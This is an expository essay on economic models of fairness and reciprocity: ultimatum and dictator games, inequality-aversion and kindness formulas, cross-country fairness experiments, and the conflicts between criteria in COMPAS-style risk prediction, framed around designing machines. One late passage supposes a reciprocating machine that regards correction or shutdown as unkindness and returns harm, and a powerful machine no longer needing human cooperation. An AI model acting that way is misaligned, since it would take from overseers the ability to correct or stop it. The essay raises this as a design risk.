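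The usual test is the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and if she refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero.

Suppose the proposer has $10 to divide and offers $2. The responder would be $6 behind, so the offer is worth 2 − 6α to her. Refusing is worth 0, because both get nothing and neither is ahead. She therefore refuses if α is above one third. The table repeats this calculation for other offers. Its last two columns use the values of α that Fehr and Schmidt assumed in 1999: 0 for 30% of people, 0.5 for 30%, 1 for 30% and 4 for 10%.

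| Offer | Value to the responder | Refused if alpha is above | Share of people who refuse | Proposer's average income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 − 8α | 0.125 | 70% | $2.70 |
| $2 | 2 − 6α | 0.33 | 70% | $2.40 |
| $3 | 3 − 4α | 0.75 | 40% | $4.20 |
| $4 | 4 − 2α | 2 | 10% | $5.40 |
| $5 | 5 | Never | 0% | $5.00 |

A proposer who cares only about money does best to offer $4, because enough responders would refuse a smaller offer. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2023) reports a similar result from experiments, in which responders end up with about 40% of the money on average. The match isn't independent evidence for the formula, though, because Fehr and Schmidt chose their values of alpha to fit earlier ultimatum games.

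β matters in the dictator game, where one player divides the money and the other has no say. Giving away a dollar costs the dictator a dollar and narrows the gap by two, so her utility changes by 2β − 1. She should keep everything if β is below 0.5 and split the money equally if it is above 0.5. Fehr and Schmidt assumed a β of 0.6 for 40% of people and lower values for the rest, so 40% should give half, for an average gift of 20%. Dictators do give away about 20% on average, but many give something between nothing and half, which nobody should do under the formula. Some later versions add squared gaps to avoid this problem.

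### Fair people in a competitive market

The formula also explains why people who refuse unfair offers in one situation accept them in another. Suppose the proposer offers $2 to two responders at once, and if both accept, chance decides which of them gets it. A responder who expects the other to accept can't prevent an unequal result by refusing. Without the $2, she is $8 behind the proposer and $2 behind the other responder, an average of $5, so the outcome is worth −5α to her. With it, the outcome is worth 2 − 3α − β, which is always better, however much she dislikes being behind, so she accepts.

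Fischbacher, Fong and Fehr (2003), in *Fairness and the Power of Competition*, tested this with students in Zurich. A single responder received 41% of the gains on average. When responders competed, the one who traded received 19% with two responders and 14% with five. Responders were more willing to accept a low offer when they expected a rival to accept it, as the formula predicts.

Fischbacher and colleagues then let two proposers compete for one responder. They kept the 1999 values of alpha and beta and added a model of random mistakes. The combined model predicted that the responder would get 83% of the money, and she got 78%. This is better evidence than fitting a formula after the fact, though Fehr helped create both the formula and the test. The result also describes how a population behaves, and a machine that serves one person needs to know about that person.

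### How much do people dislike inequality?

*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 289 estimates from 40 articles. Giving more weight to more precise estimates, it found a mean of 0.467 for alpha (the dislike of having less than the other person) and 0.331 for beta (the dislike of having more). A person with these values would refuse an offer of $2 out of $10, which has a utility of −0.8 to her, and accept $3, which has a utility of 1.1. If she divided the money herself and the other person could not refuse, she would keep all of it.

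Few people may resemble this average person. About 40% of the estimates of alpha were zero or negative, meaning those participants didn't mind being behind or even liked it. Alpha was larger than beta in only about 40% of the studies' paired estimates, contrary to Fehr and Schmidt's assumption.

The estimates also depend on the task. The unweighted mean of alpha was 0.63 in games where both players make decisions, but 0.12 when one person chose between divisions of money. An offer of $2 is worth −1.8 to someone with the first value and 1.3 to someone with the second, so a machine would predict refusal or acceptance depending on which kind of experiment its designer had relied on. Nunnari and Pozzi think the higher figure partly reflects reciprocity. A responder who refuses $2 may dislike having less than the other player, but she may also be angry with the person who made the offer.

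People also differ greatly. Fehr and Charness compare studies that sorted participants by their choices between divisions of money. In five samples of students, between 7% and 12% were averse to inequality whether they had more or less than others, and between 29% and 58% were selfish. In four samples of the general population, between 23% and 68% were averse to inequality and between 5% and 20% were selfish. A designer who took alpha and beta from experiments on students would underestimate how much most people care about equality.

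It is less clear whether one person's alpha and beta predict her behaviour in a different game. In 2011 Mariana Blanco, Dirk Engelmann and Hans-Theo Normann estimated both numbers for each participant from ultimatum and dictator games, then had the same people play a prisoner's dilemma and a game about contributing to a shared fund. The formula predicted the group's behaviour fairly well, but individuals' behaviour less well. Using a different formula, James Andreoni and John Miller predicted from people's choices as dictators how much others would contribute to a shared fund. Their predictions were good for the first round but much too high for the last, by which time many people had stopped contributing. In their 2006 handbook chapter on such models, Fehr and Schmidt point out that a fixed concern for others can't explain this decline, whereas people who cooperate only if others do would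 stop once they saw enough selfish behaviour.

### Equality or a larger total

Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin doubted that people dislike being behind in itself. In an experiment they published in 2002, people chose between 400 each and a division that gave them 400 and someone else 750. Anyone with an alpha above zero should choose 400 each, because the other division is worth only 400 − 350α to her. But 69% let the other person have 750. About half were willing to give up 25 to raise the other person's payoff from 400 to 750.

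Charness and Rabin proposed that people care about their own payoff, the payoff of whoever is worst off, and the total:

value = (1 − λ) × own payoff + λ × [δ × lowest payoff + (1 − δ) × total].

λ is how much a person cares about the group, and δ is how much of that concern goes to whoever has least. If a person has λ = 0.4 and δ = 0.5, a division of 400 each is worth 240 + 0.4 × 600 = 480 to her. A division that gives her 375 and the other person 750 is worth 225 + 0.4 × 750 = 525, so she gives up 25 to choose it.

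The results depend on who takes part. In another experiment, the person choosing always received 4 and could divide the rest between two others as 14 and 5, 11 and 6, or 8 and 7. The most equal division gives the group 4 less in total than the least equal one. When Fehr, Schmidt and a colleague repeated this with 458 people, 56% of economics students chose the largest total and 26% chose the most equal division. Among the other participants, 28% chose the largest total and 51% chose the most equal division. The results also depend on how large the gap is between what people receive. When Charness and Rabin asked in a questionnaire about 400 each or 400 and 2,000, 62% preferred 400 each.

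More basically, their formula never gives another person's payoff a negative weight, so it can't explain why anyone would refuse $2 in the ultimatum game. Refusing reduces the responder's own payoff, the lowest payoff and the total. Charness and Rabin therefore added a second part, in which people who misbehave count for less or even negatively. This requires three more parameters and a standard of good behaviour that everyone accepts, and Fehr and Schmidt consider the full version almost impossible to test.

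### The same offer with different alternatives

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, gave proposers only two ways to divide $10. One was always $8 for the proposer and $2 for the responder (8–2), and the other varied. About 45% of responders refused 8–2 when the proposer could have chosen 5–5, 18% refused it when both options were 8–2 and the proposer had no real choice, and 9% refused it when the only alternative was 10–0.

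In all three cases the responder could accept $2 and be $6 behind, or refuse and get nothing. Fehr and Schmidt's formula gives accepting a value of 2 − 6α each time, so anyone who refused in one case should refuse in the others. Charness and Rabin's first formula has the same problem, as does any other that depends only on what people end up with.

Another experiment by the same researchers removed equality as a reason to refuse. Refusing an 8–2 split now cost each player $2, which left the proposer with $6 and the responder with nothing, so the responder was $2 poorer and still $6 behind. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula nobody should refuse, yet 19% did, compared with 56% when a refusal left both players with nothing. So a desire for equality probably explains most refusals, and about a third reflect a wish to punish even when punishing doesn't reduce inequality.

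### Writing down kindness

Rabin had proposed a formula for reciprocity in 1993, before working with Charness. He measured how kind a person is by comparing what she gives her partner with what she could have given:

kindness = (partner's payoff − midpoint) / (highest payoff − lowest payoff).

The highest and lowest payoffs are the most and the least that she could have given her partner. To find the midpoint, we leave out any options that would be worse for both players and take the value halfway between the highest and lowest payoffs that remain. The person's utility is then

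own payoff + partner's kindness × (1 + own kindness).

A person gains by being kind to a partner who has been kind to her. If the partner has been unkind, the product is less negative when she is unkind in return.

In the prisoner's dilemma from Albarracin and colleagues' simulations, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If a player expects her partner to cooperate and thinks he expects the same of her, she expects him to give her 3 when he could give her 0, so his kindness is (3 − 1.5) / 3 = 0.5. Her own kindness is 0.5 if she cooperates and −0.5 if she defects. Cooperating is worth 3 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 3.75 to her and defecting is worth 5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 5.25, so she defects.

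But if those payoffs are in dollars and we write them in units of $10, the result changes even though the game is the same. Cooperating is now worth 0.3 + 0.75 = 1.05 and defecting 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, so she cooperates. The formula adds money to a measure of kindness that has no unit, so its result depends on the unit used for money.

Even if we settle on units of $10, the outcome depends on what the players expect. If each expects the other to defect, each regards the other as unkind, and the same calculation gives −0.15 for defecting and −0.75 for cooperating, so both defect. Mutual kindness and mutual hostility are therefore both stable, and a machine that followed the formula exactly would still need some other way to decide which to expect.

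Later writers changed how kindness is measured. Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger extended Rabin's idea to games in which people take turns. They measure kindness as the difference between what someone receives and the midpoint, without dividing by the range. Armin Falk and Urs Fischbacher start from the gap between the two players' payoffs and multiply it by an intention factor. For an unequal offer like 8–2, the factor is 1 if the proposer could have given the responder more without ending up behind her. If he could have given more only by ending up behind, the factor shrinks as the sacrifice required of him grows. If he couldn't have given more, it falls to a minimum that depends on how much the responder minds unequal outcomes that nobody intended.

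In *Fairness overrides reputation*, Güney and Newell (2013) repeated the 8–2 experiment with 50 psychology students in Australia. As in the original, the proposer's other option in one of the cases was 2–8. The students thought the offers came from other participants, but a computer generated them. The table shows how often they refused 8–2 and the kindness each formula assigns to it. We assume a minimum of 0.2 for the intention factor.

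| Proposer's other option | Kindness measured from the midpoint | Kindness with an intention factor | Refused 8–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 2 − 3.5 = −1.5 | −6 × 1 = −6 | 60% |
| 2–8 | 2 − 5 = −3 | −6 × 0.2 = −1.2 | 42% |
| 10–0 | 2 − 1 = 1 | −6 × 0.2 = −1.2 | 18% |
| None | 2 − 2 = 0 | −6 × 0.2 = −1.2 | 14% |

Neither formula gets the order right. Under the midpoint formula, 8–2 is unkindest when the alternative was 2–8, but the students refused it more often when the alternative was 5–5. They evidently blamed the proposer less for keeping $8 when his only other choice was to keep $2. The intention factor explains this. But it treats the last three rows alike, although the students refused 8–2 more than twice as often when the alternative was 2–8 as when it was 10–0.

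In a second experiment, Güney and Newell did not let the proposer choose the offer. When the alternative was 5–5, the refusal rate was 37% instead of 60%, and when it was 10–0, the rate was 15%. So people seem to compare an offer with the alternative even when nobody is to blame, and to react more strongly when somebody is.

In *Reciprocity models revisited* (2024), Hinz, Nicklisch and Sommer tested both approaches on almost 500 people online, in twelve versions of the game. Distance from the midpoint predicted refusals poorly. The intention factor did well when the proposer had two options but not when he had four. One reason is that it compares an offer with a single alternative, so one generous option can make all the less generous ones count as fully intended unkindness. Hinz and colleagues suggest judging intentions against the whole range of options, then measuring unkindness by how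 unequal the offer was. This might work better, but it would be another formula fitted to a small family of games.

All these formulas also treat kindness and unkindness symmetrically, but people tend to return harm more reliably than favours. In an experiment by Theo Offerman, 83% of people punished a harmful choice when another person had made it, compared with 17% when it was random. For helpful choices, 75% returned the favour when the choice was deliberate and 50% when it was random, a difference that could easily be due to chance in such a small experiment. Fehr and Charness describe a similar asymmetry in the workplace. When an employer who had suggested a wage of €15 an hour paid €10, productivity fell by 21%, but it hardly changed when the employer paid €20.

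### Why payoffs aren't enough

A machine that judges outcomes only by how much money each person has can't represent reciprocity, because the same division of money can be kind in one case and insulting in another. A defender of utility functions could reply, as with Allais's problem, that the outcomes are different. A function over whole histories can give "$2 when I could have had $5" a different number from "$2 when I could have had nothing".

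This reply is partly right, and a machine could record the options each person had. But whether an act is kind also depends on what the person doing it believes. In an experiment by John Kagel and colleagues, players divided 100 chips that were worth three times as much to the proposer as to the responder, so an equal division of the money would give the responder 75 chips. Responders refused unequal divisions much more often if they knew that the proposer knew what the chips were worth. Offering 50 chips is an honest mistake if the proposer thinks they are worth the same to both players, but it is greedy if the proposer knows they are worth less to the responder.

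Options and payoffs can be the same in both cases, so the machine would have to include in each history what people believed about each other. It could rarely observe these beliefs directly, so it would have to infer them from behaviour, which requires the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed can't be derived from behaviour. It would also have to decide which beliefs excuse a person. A proposer who never asked what the chips were worth didn't know his offer was unequal, but the responder may still think he should have asked.

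Researchers who want to identify reciprocity have the same problem. Fehr and Charness point out that most experimenters decide for themselves which actions are kind instead of asking the participants. If workers don't return the favour of a higher wage, they may not be reciprocal, or they may not have thought the wage was a favour.

### Learning agents that dislike inequality

Inequality aversion is much easier to program than reciprocity, because the machine only has to compare payoffs. In 2018 Edward Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind and elsewhere gave a version of Fehr and Schmidt's formula to groups of five learning agents. In one of their games, which was like Mohamed and colleagues' river game, an agent may clean the river now and benefit from the apples only later. Each agent therefore compared running totals of rewards, in which older rewards counted for less. If the agents had compared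 only their rewards at each moment, the formula would have registered inequality every time one of them ate an apple.

The two halves of the formula helped in different games. In the river game, agents cooperated more when they disliked being ahead. An agent that ate while others cleaned lost part of its reward, so it had a reason to clean. Disliking being behind didn't help there, but it helped a great deal in a second game, in which apples grow back only if the agents leave enough on the trees. The agents could fine one another, and those that disliked being behind fined the ones that took too much. One such agent in a group of five was enough to improve the result.

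These agents knew each other's exact rewards, whereas Mohamed and colleagues' agents had to guess them, as a machine would with real people. An agent that dislikes being ahead is also easy to exploit, because it keeps cleaning the river even if its partners never help.

In 2019 Tom Eccles, Hughes and colleagues tried to address exploitation by building agents that reciprocate. Each learned to judge how helpful another agent's behaviour was and to be about as helpful in return. Selfish agents that played alongside them learned to help the group, because doing so now brought them help in return. This reciprocity is simpler than Rabin's because the agents respond to what others do without considering what they believed or intended.

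### Those who can't return a favour

In 1751 the philosopher David Hume imagined a species of rational creatures living among us, too weak to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought we would be bound to treat them gently out of humanity but not out of justice, because neither side would gain anything from rules. Critics such as the philosopher Allen Buchanan see this as a reason to reject accounts of justice based on reciprocity. An infant, a cow and a person born in 200 years can all suffer from what we do now, and none of them can benefit us in return.

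In Rabin's formula, a newborn baby's kindness is 0 because it has no options to choose between. The second term, which is multiplied by that kindness, is then also 0, so the adult's utility is just her own payoff. A machine that followed the formula would have no reason to feed the baby. Falk and Fischbacher's version does a little better because its minimum intention factor keeps some concern for unequal outcomes that nobody intended.

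Fehr and Schmidt's formula doesn't require anyone to reciprocate. If an adult has 10 and a baby has 2, the gap is 8 whether or not the baby can give anything back. But the designer has to decide whose payoffs to compare, and Fehr and Schmidt say that very little is known about how people choose whom to compare themselves with. The formula also gives strange results when other people will be better off than we are. If our grandchildren will be twice as rich as us, a machine acting for someone with a positive alpha would have a reason to make them poorer.

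The formula also doesn't protect someone who depends on others to object. In an experiment by Werner Güth and Eric van Damme, a proposer divided money among himself, a responder who could refuse, and a third person who could do nothing. Proposers gave the responder a substantial share and the third person little or nothing. The researchers found no refusal that was clearly due to the third person's low share. Fehr and Schmidt show that their formula predicts this. If the division is 5, 5 and 0, the responder has as much as the proposer and more than the third person, so accepting is worth 5 − 2.5β to her. Refusing would leave her with nothing, so with β below 1 she always accepts, however much she pities the third person.

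One reply is that we can repay a favour to someone other than the person who did it. Adults cared for us when we were infants, and we repay them by caring for the next generation. We inherited roads, medicines and libraries from people we can't repay, so perhaps we owe something similar to people who can't repay us. This describes how many people think about children and the future. But it doesn't explain why a debt to one person should be payable to another, and it gives us no reason to spare the cow. It would also allow a generation whose parents left it nothing to leave nothing to its own children.

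Another reply is that the weak can have strong allies. In an experiment by Fehr and Fischbacher, a dictator decided how much to give a powerless recipient while a third person watched. The third person could spend her own money to reduce the dictator's payoff, and roughly 60% did so. A machine that cared how people would respond to it might therefore treat infants and animals well because parents and animal defenders would object. This protects infants and animals only while they have allies who can object.

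The most convincing reply is to concede that reciprocity is not enough. People who return favours also feel compassion, and a designer could combine a rule of reciprocity among those who can take part with a protection that doesn't depend on repayment, either a social minimum for everybody or a weight on the welfare of anyone who can suffer. The designer would have to decide how much protection each of these gives, and reciprocity provides no guidance on this.

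### Those who don't need to

Reciprocity may also fail when an agent is too powerful to need anyone's cooperation. Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each stops cooperating for good if the other defects. A selfish agent can defect and get 5 now and 1 in every later round, or cooperate and get 3 in every round. Cooperating is worthwhile if the agent values each round at least half as much as the one before. If its partner is weaker and can only reduce its later payoffs to 2.9, that threshold rises from half to 95%. If the partner can't reduce them below 3, cooperating is never worthwhile.

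People respond to this kind of power too. In one variant of the ultimatum game, a responder who refuses an offer loses only his own share, and most proposers were willing to make very unfair offers. Generosity in the dictator game varies so much between experiments that Fehr and Schmidt compare studying it to testing the laws of gravity with a table tennis ball. In one experiment everybody gave something, while in two others about 90% gave nothing.

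The standard reply is that people return favours even when they have nothing to gain. In many ultimatum and dictator games, the players are anonymous and meet only once, yet responders still punish unfairness at their own expense. A machine could likewise be built with reciprocity as one of its aims instead of a means to something else. It would then have a reason to return our favours however powerful it became.

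But a machine that truly reciprocated would also return harm, so it would need some view of what counts as harm to itself. It might regard being corrected or switched off as unkind, especially if it believed its designers had gentler options. A designer could try to make the machine return kindness but ignore injury. That would remove the threat of retaliation, but the machine's treatment of people would still depend on what they had done for it, and people might soon have little left to offer a powerful machine.

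## Is there one concept of fairness to specify?

Fehr and Schmidt's formula treats equal payoffs as the fair result. This suited the experiments they wanted to explain, in which nobody had earned the money. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022), in *Attitudes to inequality*, point out that an equal split is then fair under every common view of fairness. People disagree when the money comes from work, choices or luck. A designer who wants a fair machine needs to know whether people who disagree are applying one concept differently or using the same name for several concepts.

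### Three views of the same earnings

Suppose Ana weaves six baskets and Ben weaves four of the same quality. Ana sells hers for $1 each. Ben happens to meet a rich tourist, who pays him $3 each. Together they have $18.

| View | What makes a division fair | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | Equal shares | $9 | $9 |
| Meritocratic | Shares in proportion to what each produced | $10.80 | $7.20 |
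| Libertarian | Each keeps what he or she earned | $6 | $12 |

Almås and colleagues write the views as formulas. If X is the total, a is the number of baskets each person made and p is the price each received, Ana's fair share is

egalitarian: X / 2

meritocratic: X × a(Ana) / (a(Ana) + a(Ben))

libertarian: X × a(Ana)p(Ana) / (a(Ana)p(Ana) + a(Ben)p(Ben)).

The egalitarian, meritocratic and libertarian views of fairness are all precise enough for a machine to calculate, but they differ in which causes of inequality they accept. Egalitarians accept neither effort nor luck, meritocrats accept only effort, and libertarians accept both, as long as nobody cheated.

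### An experiment in 60 countries

*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025; published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in September 2026) is the largest test of how many people hold each view. More than 65,000 people in 60 countries each decided how to pay two real workers from an online labour market, one of whom had $6 and the other nothing. The people deciding, whom economists call spectators, gained nothing either way, so selfishness couldn't affect their choices.

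Spectators saw one of three versions, assigned at random. In the luck version, a lottery had determined who got the $6. In the merit version, the $6 went to the more productive worker. In both versions, spectators could leave the money alone, change the split to $4.50 and $1.50, or give each worker $3. The third version again used a lottery, but half of any money taken from the winner was lost. The options were $6 and nothing, $3.60 and $1.20, or $2 each.

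Almås and colleagues measured inequality as the difference between the workers' pay divided by their total pay. This gives 1 if one worker keeps everything, 0.5 for the middle option and 0 for equal pay. Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice*, a newspaper column about the study, reports averages of 0.37 when the inequality came from luck, 0.68 when it came from merit and 0.42 when redistribution was costly. In draft slides with the same title as the paper, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2020) estimated that merit raised the average by 0.26, compared with 0.31 from the column's figures, and that the cost raised it by 0.05. In both sources, merit raised the average at least five times as much as the cost of redistribution did.

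Each spectator saw only one version, so Almås and colleagues can't determine any individual's view and compare groups instead. Suppose 70% of spectators accept inequality caused by merit and 20% accept inequality caused by luck. The 30% who equalise pay despite differences in merit are egalitarians, the 20% who accept inequality caused by luck are libertarians, and the remaining 50% are meritocrats. This assumes that anyone who accepts inequality caused by luck would also accept it when caused by merit.

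Il Sole 24 Ore reports that about 50% of people worldwide are meritocratic, 30% egalitarian and just under 20% libertarian. These shares are rough. The average of 0.37 for luck means that at least 37% of spectators accepted some inequality, since no choice scores above 1. The libertarian share can therefore be below 20% only if it excludes most people who chose $4.50 and $1.50. Those people may be half-hearted libertarians or half-hearted egalitarians, and the size of each group depends on how we classify them.

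### How countries differ

Almås and colleagues found that the meritocratic view is most common in the West, while the other two views have substantial support in many countries. In their 2022 account, the share of meritocrats correlates at 0.62 with the logarithm of national income per person. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that meritocrats make up more than 60% of people in Northern Europe and North America, and egalitarians more than 45% in some African and Latin American countries.

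Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, says in Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* that Norwegian spectators left the least inequality overall and Chinese spectators the most. The libertarian view was most common in China and India, but accounts differ on how common it was. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that 35–40% of people in China and parts of East Asia accept inequality due to luck, whereas AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a press release on the published study, reports that most people in China and India opposed redistributing gains due to luck.

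The draft slides rank all 60 countries by how much inequality their spectators left. In this table, 1 is the most equal.

| Country | Rank when luck decided | Rank when merit decided |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 9 |
| Australia | 6 | 51 |
| United States | 28 | 57 |
| Bangladesh | 40 | 1 |
| India | 58 | 36 |
| China | 60 | 58 |

Most countries had about 1,000 spectators, split between three versions of the experiment, so chance may have moved some countries several places in the rankings. But chance is unlikely to explain the results for Australia and Bangladesh. Australians were among the most willing to equalise after a lottery and among the least willing after a contest, while Bangladeshis showed the opposite pattern. If countries differed only in how strongly their people disliked inequality, the two rankings would be about the same. A single value of alpha or beta for each country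 would therefore miss much of the difference between countries.

An earlier experiment by Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden compared the United States and Norway. The two countries had similar shares of meritocrats, but more Americans were libertarians and more Norwegians were egalitarians. Americans often describe their country as a meritocracy, but an institution that lets people keep gains from luck is closer to the libertarian view.

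### What the choices may hide

A spectator who leaves $6 with a lottery winner may think the result is fair, or she may think it unfair but feel she has no right to take a stranger's money. Tungodden raises another possibility, that "luck" means different things to different people. In some cultures, people believe that everything that happens has a meaning, so they may think the winner of a lottery was meant to win.

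Surveys give some reason to take these doubts seriously. *Inequality acceptance in China* (Urban, 2025) describes a study in which people in China, like Americans, rated hard work and talent as much fairer sources of inequality than luck. This finding and the experiment's result can both be true, because someone can consider luck a poor reason for inequality and still not want to intervene. But the study suggests that China and the West differ less in what people call fair than in what they do about it.

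The difference in behaviour extends beyond adults' pay to money given to children. *Fair or Unfair?* (Urban, 2025) describes an experiment with over 6,000 adults in Shanghai and Norway, in which two children did the same task but only one received money. Norwegians were far more inclined to equalise the payments. According to Tungodden, people in China accepted almost as much inequality due to luck between five-year-olds as between adults, while Norwegians accepted almost none between children.

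Beliefs about facts can also look like views about fairness. Two meritocrats will disagree about taxing the rich if one thinks wealth comes from hard work and the other thinks it comes from luck. Almås and colleagues found that people worldwide believe luck matters more than merit in creating inequality, and that such beliefs help to explain their attitudes to redistribution. Their spectators knew why one worker had been paid, but people outside experiments have to guess. Cappelen, de Haan and Tungodden show that mistakes in guessing can disguise a person's view of fairness. In many situations, meritocrats act like egalitarians if they ignore new evidence about who deserved what, and like libertarians if they ignore how often merit or luck is the cause in general. A machine that inferred their principles from their choices would misclassify them.

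### Fairness in small-scale societies

Gallup interviewed ordinary people in 60 countries, but nearly all of them live in states with markets and wages. In 2001 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues reported experiments in 15 small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and small farmers. In the ultimatum game, average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to about 58% in Lamalera, an Indonesian whaling village. As Almås and colleagues recount, people in every society departed substantially from pure selfishness. Offers were higher where there was more market trade and where people gain more by working together, while a person's own characteristics predicted little.

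Some details suggest that people applied rules from everyday life. Whalers in Lamalera need large crews and have elaborate rules for dividing the catch. The Orma of Kenya recognised a game about contributing to a shared fund as a harambee, a local collection for projects such as schools, and gave generously. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, proposers often offered more than half, and responders often refused. In those societies, accepting a large gift puts a person in debt to the giver, who can demand repayment at an awkward time. A dislike of ending up with less than the other player can't explain why someone would refuse 60%.

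The Machiguenga accepted nearly every offer, however low. Many seemed to feel they had been unlucky to be the responder, rather than wronged by the proposer. They may not have thought that a stranger should share a windfall with them, in which case a low offer broke no rule.

In a 2019 study, Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues looked for common ground in ethnographies (anthropologists' written accounts) of 60 societies. They searched for judgements about whether seven kinds of cooperation were morally good or bad: helping relatives, supporting one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting others' property. Of the 962 judgements they found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where openly stealing from someone could be admired because it showed dominance.

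This is good evidence that people in very different societies value similar kinds of cooperation, though it depends on what the anthropologists chose to write down. It is weaker evidence that they agree about fairness, because an equal split, a split by need and taking turns all count as dividing a disputed resource. Two villages can both approve of fair division and still divide the same harvest differently.

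### Equality and proportionality

Questionnaires have a similar problem if they treat fairness as one thing. Moral foundations theory, a psychological framework that sorts moral concerns into a few basic kinds, originally had a single category for fairness. In 2023 Mohammad Atari and colleagues revised its questionnaire to ask separately about equality (for example, whether the world would be better if everyone earned the same) and proportionality (for example, whether harder workers should end up with more money). They tested the new version on 3,902 people in 19 populations.

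Atari and colleagues found that people who agreed strongly with one equality item tended to agree strongly with the others. The same was true of the proportionality items, but the two sets were distinct. If all the items measured one concern, people who agreed strongly with any one of them would tend to agree strongly with all the rest. People can care a lot about both equality and proportionality, or about neither, so the two are not just opposite ends of a scale.

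The balance between them changes as people grow up. Almås and colleagues describe a study of Norwegian schoolchildren in which most fifth-graders were egalitarian, while from seventh grade onwards the meritocratic view was the most common. Experience can also affect it. In an American experiment that randomly assigned three- and four-year-olds to preschool, more than two years later those who attended were more egalitarian than a control group. Adults who had been unemployed were less willing to reward people for their output.

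These findings make it hard to treat any one of the three views as the natural concept of fairness. The data can't show whose judgements a designer should prefer. Choosing those of young children, on the grounds that culture has influenced them less, would lead to equality, while choosing those of adults in rich countries would lead to merit.

### When precise criteria conflict

Research on prediction software suggests that defining fairness precisely may not settle disagreements about it. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Among defendants in one Florida county who were not charged with a new crime within two years, the program had rated 45% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. ProPublica considered this unfair. The company that sold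 the program replied that it was fair because a high rating was about equally likely to be correct for either group.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 why both claims could be true. Suppose a test flags people it expects to reoffend. A group's base rate is the share of its members who really will. Its false-positive rate is the share of those who won't reoffend whom the test flags anyway. For any group,

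false-positive rate = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − accuracy of flags) / accuracy of flags] × (1 − miss rate),

where the accuracy of flags is the share of flagged people who do reoffend, and the miss rate is the share of reoffenders whom the test fails to flag. If two groups have different base rates but the same accuracy of flags and the same miss rate, their false-positive rates have to differ.

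For example, suppose a test is used to predict reoffending in two groups of 100 people, where 50% of the first group and 20% of the second will reoffend. In both groups, 80% of the people the test flags will reoffend, and it misses 20% of those who will.

| | Base rate of 50% | Base rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Rightly flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Wrongly flagged | 10 | 4 |
| Won't reoffend | 50 | 80 |
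| False-positive rate | 10 / 50 = 20% | 4 / 80 = 5% |

An innocent person in the first group is four times as likely to be flagged as one in the second. The designer can remove this difference only by creating another. If she wants a false-positive rate of 20% in both groups and keeps the same miss rate, the test must wrongly flag 16 people in the second group as well as the 16 it rightly flags. Flags would then be right 80% of the time in the first group and 50% in the second. If she wants a false-positive rate of 5% in both groups and keeps the flags equally accurate, the test can catch only 10 of the 50 reoffenders in the first group, so it misses 80% of them instead of 20%.

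The conflict disappears if the groups have the same base rate. It also disappears if the test never flags anyone wrongly, because both false-positive rates are then zero. It shrinks gradually as either condition comes closer to being met. With base rates of 50% and 48%, the false-positive rates would be 20% and 18.5%, a difference few people would mind. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result in 2016 for programs that give each person a probability instead of a flag.

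These results show that no test can meet all the criteria at once, but fairness may not require all of them. In 2021 the philosopher Brian Hedden argued that it doesn't, using an example with coins. Suppose everyone in two rooms has a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, either 80% or 20%. A predictor reads the labels and forecasts heads only for the 80% coins. The first room has 50 coins of each kind, and the second has 20 of the 80% coins and 80 of the others. On average, the predictor wrongly forecasts heads for 10 of the 50 people in the first room who get tails, or 20%. In the second room it does so for 4 of 68, or about 6%. Yet it treats everyone with the same kind of coin alike and uses the best information anyone could have, so it doesn't seem to treat anyone unfairly.

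Hedden's example is a strong argument against treating unequal false-positive rates as proof of unfairness. But defendants, unlike the coins in his example, have no label giving their true chance of reoffending. Courts learn about crimes mostly through arrests, and if the police watch one group more closely, its recorded base rate will be too high. Unequal error rates may then reflect an injustice that the program passes on. Deciding whether they do requires information about policing, which none of the formulas contains.

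### One concept or several?

On one reading, people share a single concept of fairness but weigh its parts differently. They agree that a difference in treatment needs a good reason, and that equality, effort, need and prior ownership can all matter, but they disagree about how much. This explains why people who call opposite policies fair think they are arguing about the same thing. The reading also fits Curry's survey and the finding that people around the world, on average, accept merit more readily than luck. Bechert and Osberg (2026), in *Great Plains, Few Peaks*, also find more agreement than national comparisons suggest. They argue that most countries have similar egalitarian majorities, and that the important differences are between these majorities and less egalitarian minorities.

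On the other reading, "fair" is one word for several concepts, like "bank". Atari's results and the rankings of Australia and Bangladesh fit this reading better. They don't prove it, because someone who believes in a single concept could explain them with separate weights for equality, effort and luck. But the more weights she adds, the less she can predict, which was also the problem with utility functions over whole histories.

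The readings could be tested if researchers could measure weights and ideals separately. This is difficult when people have something to gain. Almås and colleagues suggest the formula

value = y − β(y − m)² / 2X,

where y is what a person keeps, m is what she thinks would be fair, X is the total and β is how much she cares about fairness. (Their full version has a further term for wasted money.) The best choice for her is y = m + X/β. Suppose two people each have $10 to divide with a partner, and each produced 60% of it. An egalitarian with a β of 5 keeps 5 + 2 = $7. A meritocrat with a β of 10 keeps 6 + 1 = $7. To tell them apart, we could change who did the work. If each of them had produced 40% instead, the egalitarian would still keep $7 but the meritocrat would keep 4 + 1 = $5.

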